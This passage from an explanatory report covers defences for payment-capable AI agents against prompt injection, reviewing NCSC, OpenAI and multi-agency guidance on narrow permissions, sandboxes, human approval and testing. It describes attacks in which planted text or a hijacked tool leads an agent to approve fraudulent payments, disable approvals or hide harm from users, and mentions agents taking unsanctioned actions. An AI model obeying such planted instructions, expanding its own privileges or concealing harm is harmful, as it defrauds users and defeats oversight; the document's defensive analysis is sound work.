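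Some claims by design, such as the payment limit, can be checked at once, so the argument for caution applies mainly to protections that depend on a model's judgment. But even a mathematical proof covers only the dangers its authors considered. Böhme's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proof showed that seL4 kept information confidential under a stated policy, but it didn't cover Spectre, an attack discovered later that works out secrets from tiny differences in processor timing. A payment limit could fail in a similar way if its designers forgot that the agent can also buy gift cards.

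### What official bodies and OpenAI advise

In December 2025, the NCSC's David C wrote that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. He added that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI was more hopeful, though, and said it wanted users to be able to trust an agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison with scams misleading. One difference is that a scammer has to fool each person separately, while the same planted text may work on many copies of a model.

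*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) contains the most detailed official advice. Australia's cyber security centre wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including CISA, which announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until standards and tests mature. Read literally, this rules out most agents that can make payments. OpenAI lets its browser agent make purchases but designs it to ask the user for confirmation. The agencies' rule is better where one mistake could be very expensive, but it seems too strict for small payments under a firm limit.

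**Narrow permissions.** The agencies describe an invented company that, to save time, gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the agent's own account made the changes. The agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires, checking permission at every request, and using credentials that expire when the job ends. They also recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges, which addresses the kind of weakness that let AgentForger turn off approval for emails.

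Under an even simpler rule that David C passes on, a model that reads someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software limits the refunds. In ChatGPT, a check called Safe Url looks for conversation information that is about to be sent to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says most attempted thefts it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it gives no overall success rate for either protection. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that worked in half of the tests with a particular user request.

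Neither OpenAI nor the agencies compare losses with and without narrow permissions. The best evidence for narrow permissions comes from tests of CaMeL and Progent, in which ordinary software that restricted an agent's actions greatly reduced successful attacks. Both tests used a benchmark rather than real companies, but the other recommendations have weaker support.

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend starting an agent with little access and autonomy, increasing both gradually, and reducing them again after failures. The case for this staged release rests on reasoning rather than measurement. It limits losses while staff learn how the agent handles ordinary work. But a trial without incidents is weak evidence that the agent can resist attack, since thieves have no reason to attack an agent that can't yet pay anyone, and even a flawed release may go unexploited at first. A company should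 therefore test the agent with its new permissions against adaptive attacks before using those permissions on real accounts.

The NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should always run agents in a sandbox, which controls what they can communicate with, and should be able to stop them immediately. The incidents involved the models' own actions, but a sandbox also limits what an outside attacker can do with an agent. Stopping an agent is less useful after it has done something harmful, such as sending money to an attacker. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in a statement that detecting incidents afterwards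 would not be enough.

**Human approval.** The six agencies want a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. There is some evidence that human review helps, though only from one test case. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says that a UK AISI incident report identified human review and good security practice as critical to limiting the damage. Attackers also have ways around approval. Contestants in 2026 got agents to hide the harm from users, and a person who sees only the agent's summary could unknowingly approve a fraudulent payment. The approval screen should therefore take the amount and the recipient's account directly from the payment system.

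Agents can also act faster than people can review their actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. If an agent makes 400 requests a day and each takes a minute to check, one person would spend nearly seven hours a day checking them and would probably stop reading carefully. Approval is more likely to work if the company reserves it for a few important actions and uses fixed limits for the rest.

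The agencies advise organisations to keep testing agents throughout their use, including with different tools, models and levels of autonomy. They admit that small changes in wording can change the results of current tests, and that gaps in the tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. OpenAI's automated attacker is good evidence that renewed testing finds flaws earlier tests missed. But OpenAI's post doesn't give success rates before and after it retrained Atlas, so readers can't tell how much the retraining helped.

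Companies that can't run such tests themselves can hire outsiders. CREST, a non-profit that accredits security companies, has launched a standard for firms that test AI systems, according to Professional Security. Accreditation can show that a firm meets agreed requirements, but the buyer still needs to know whether the firm's attacks adapt to the system's defences and how often they have broken other systems' defences.
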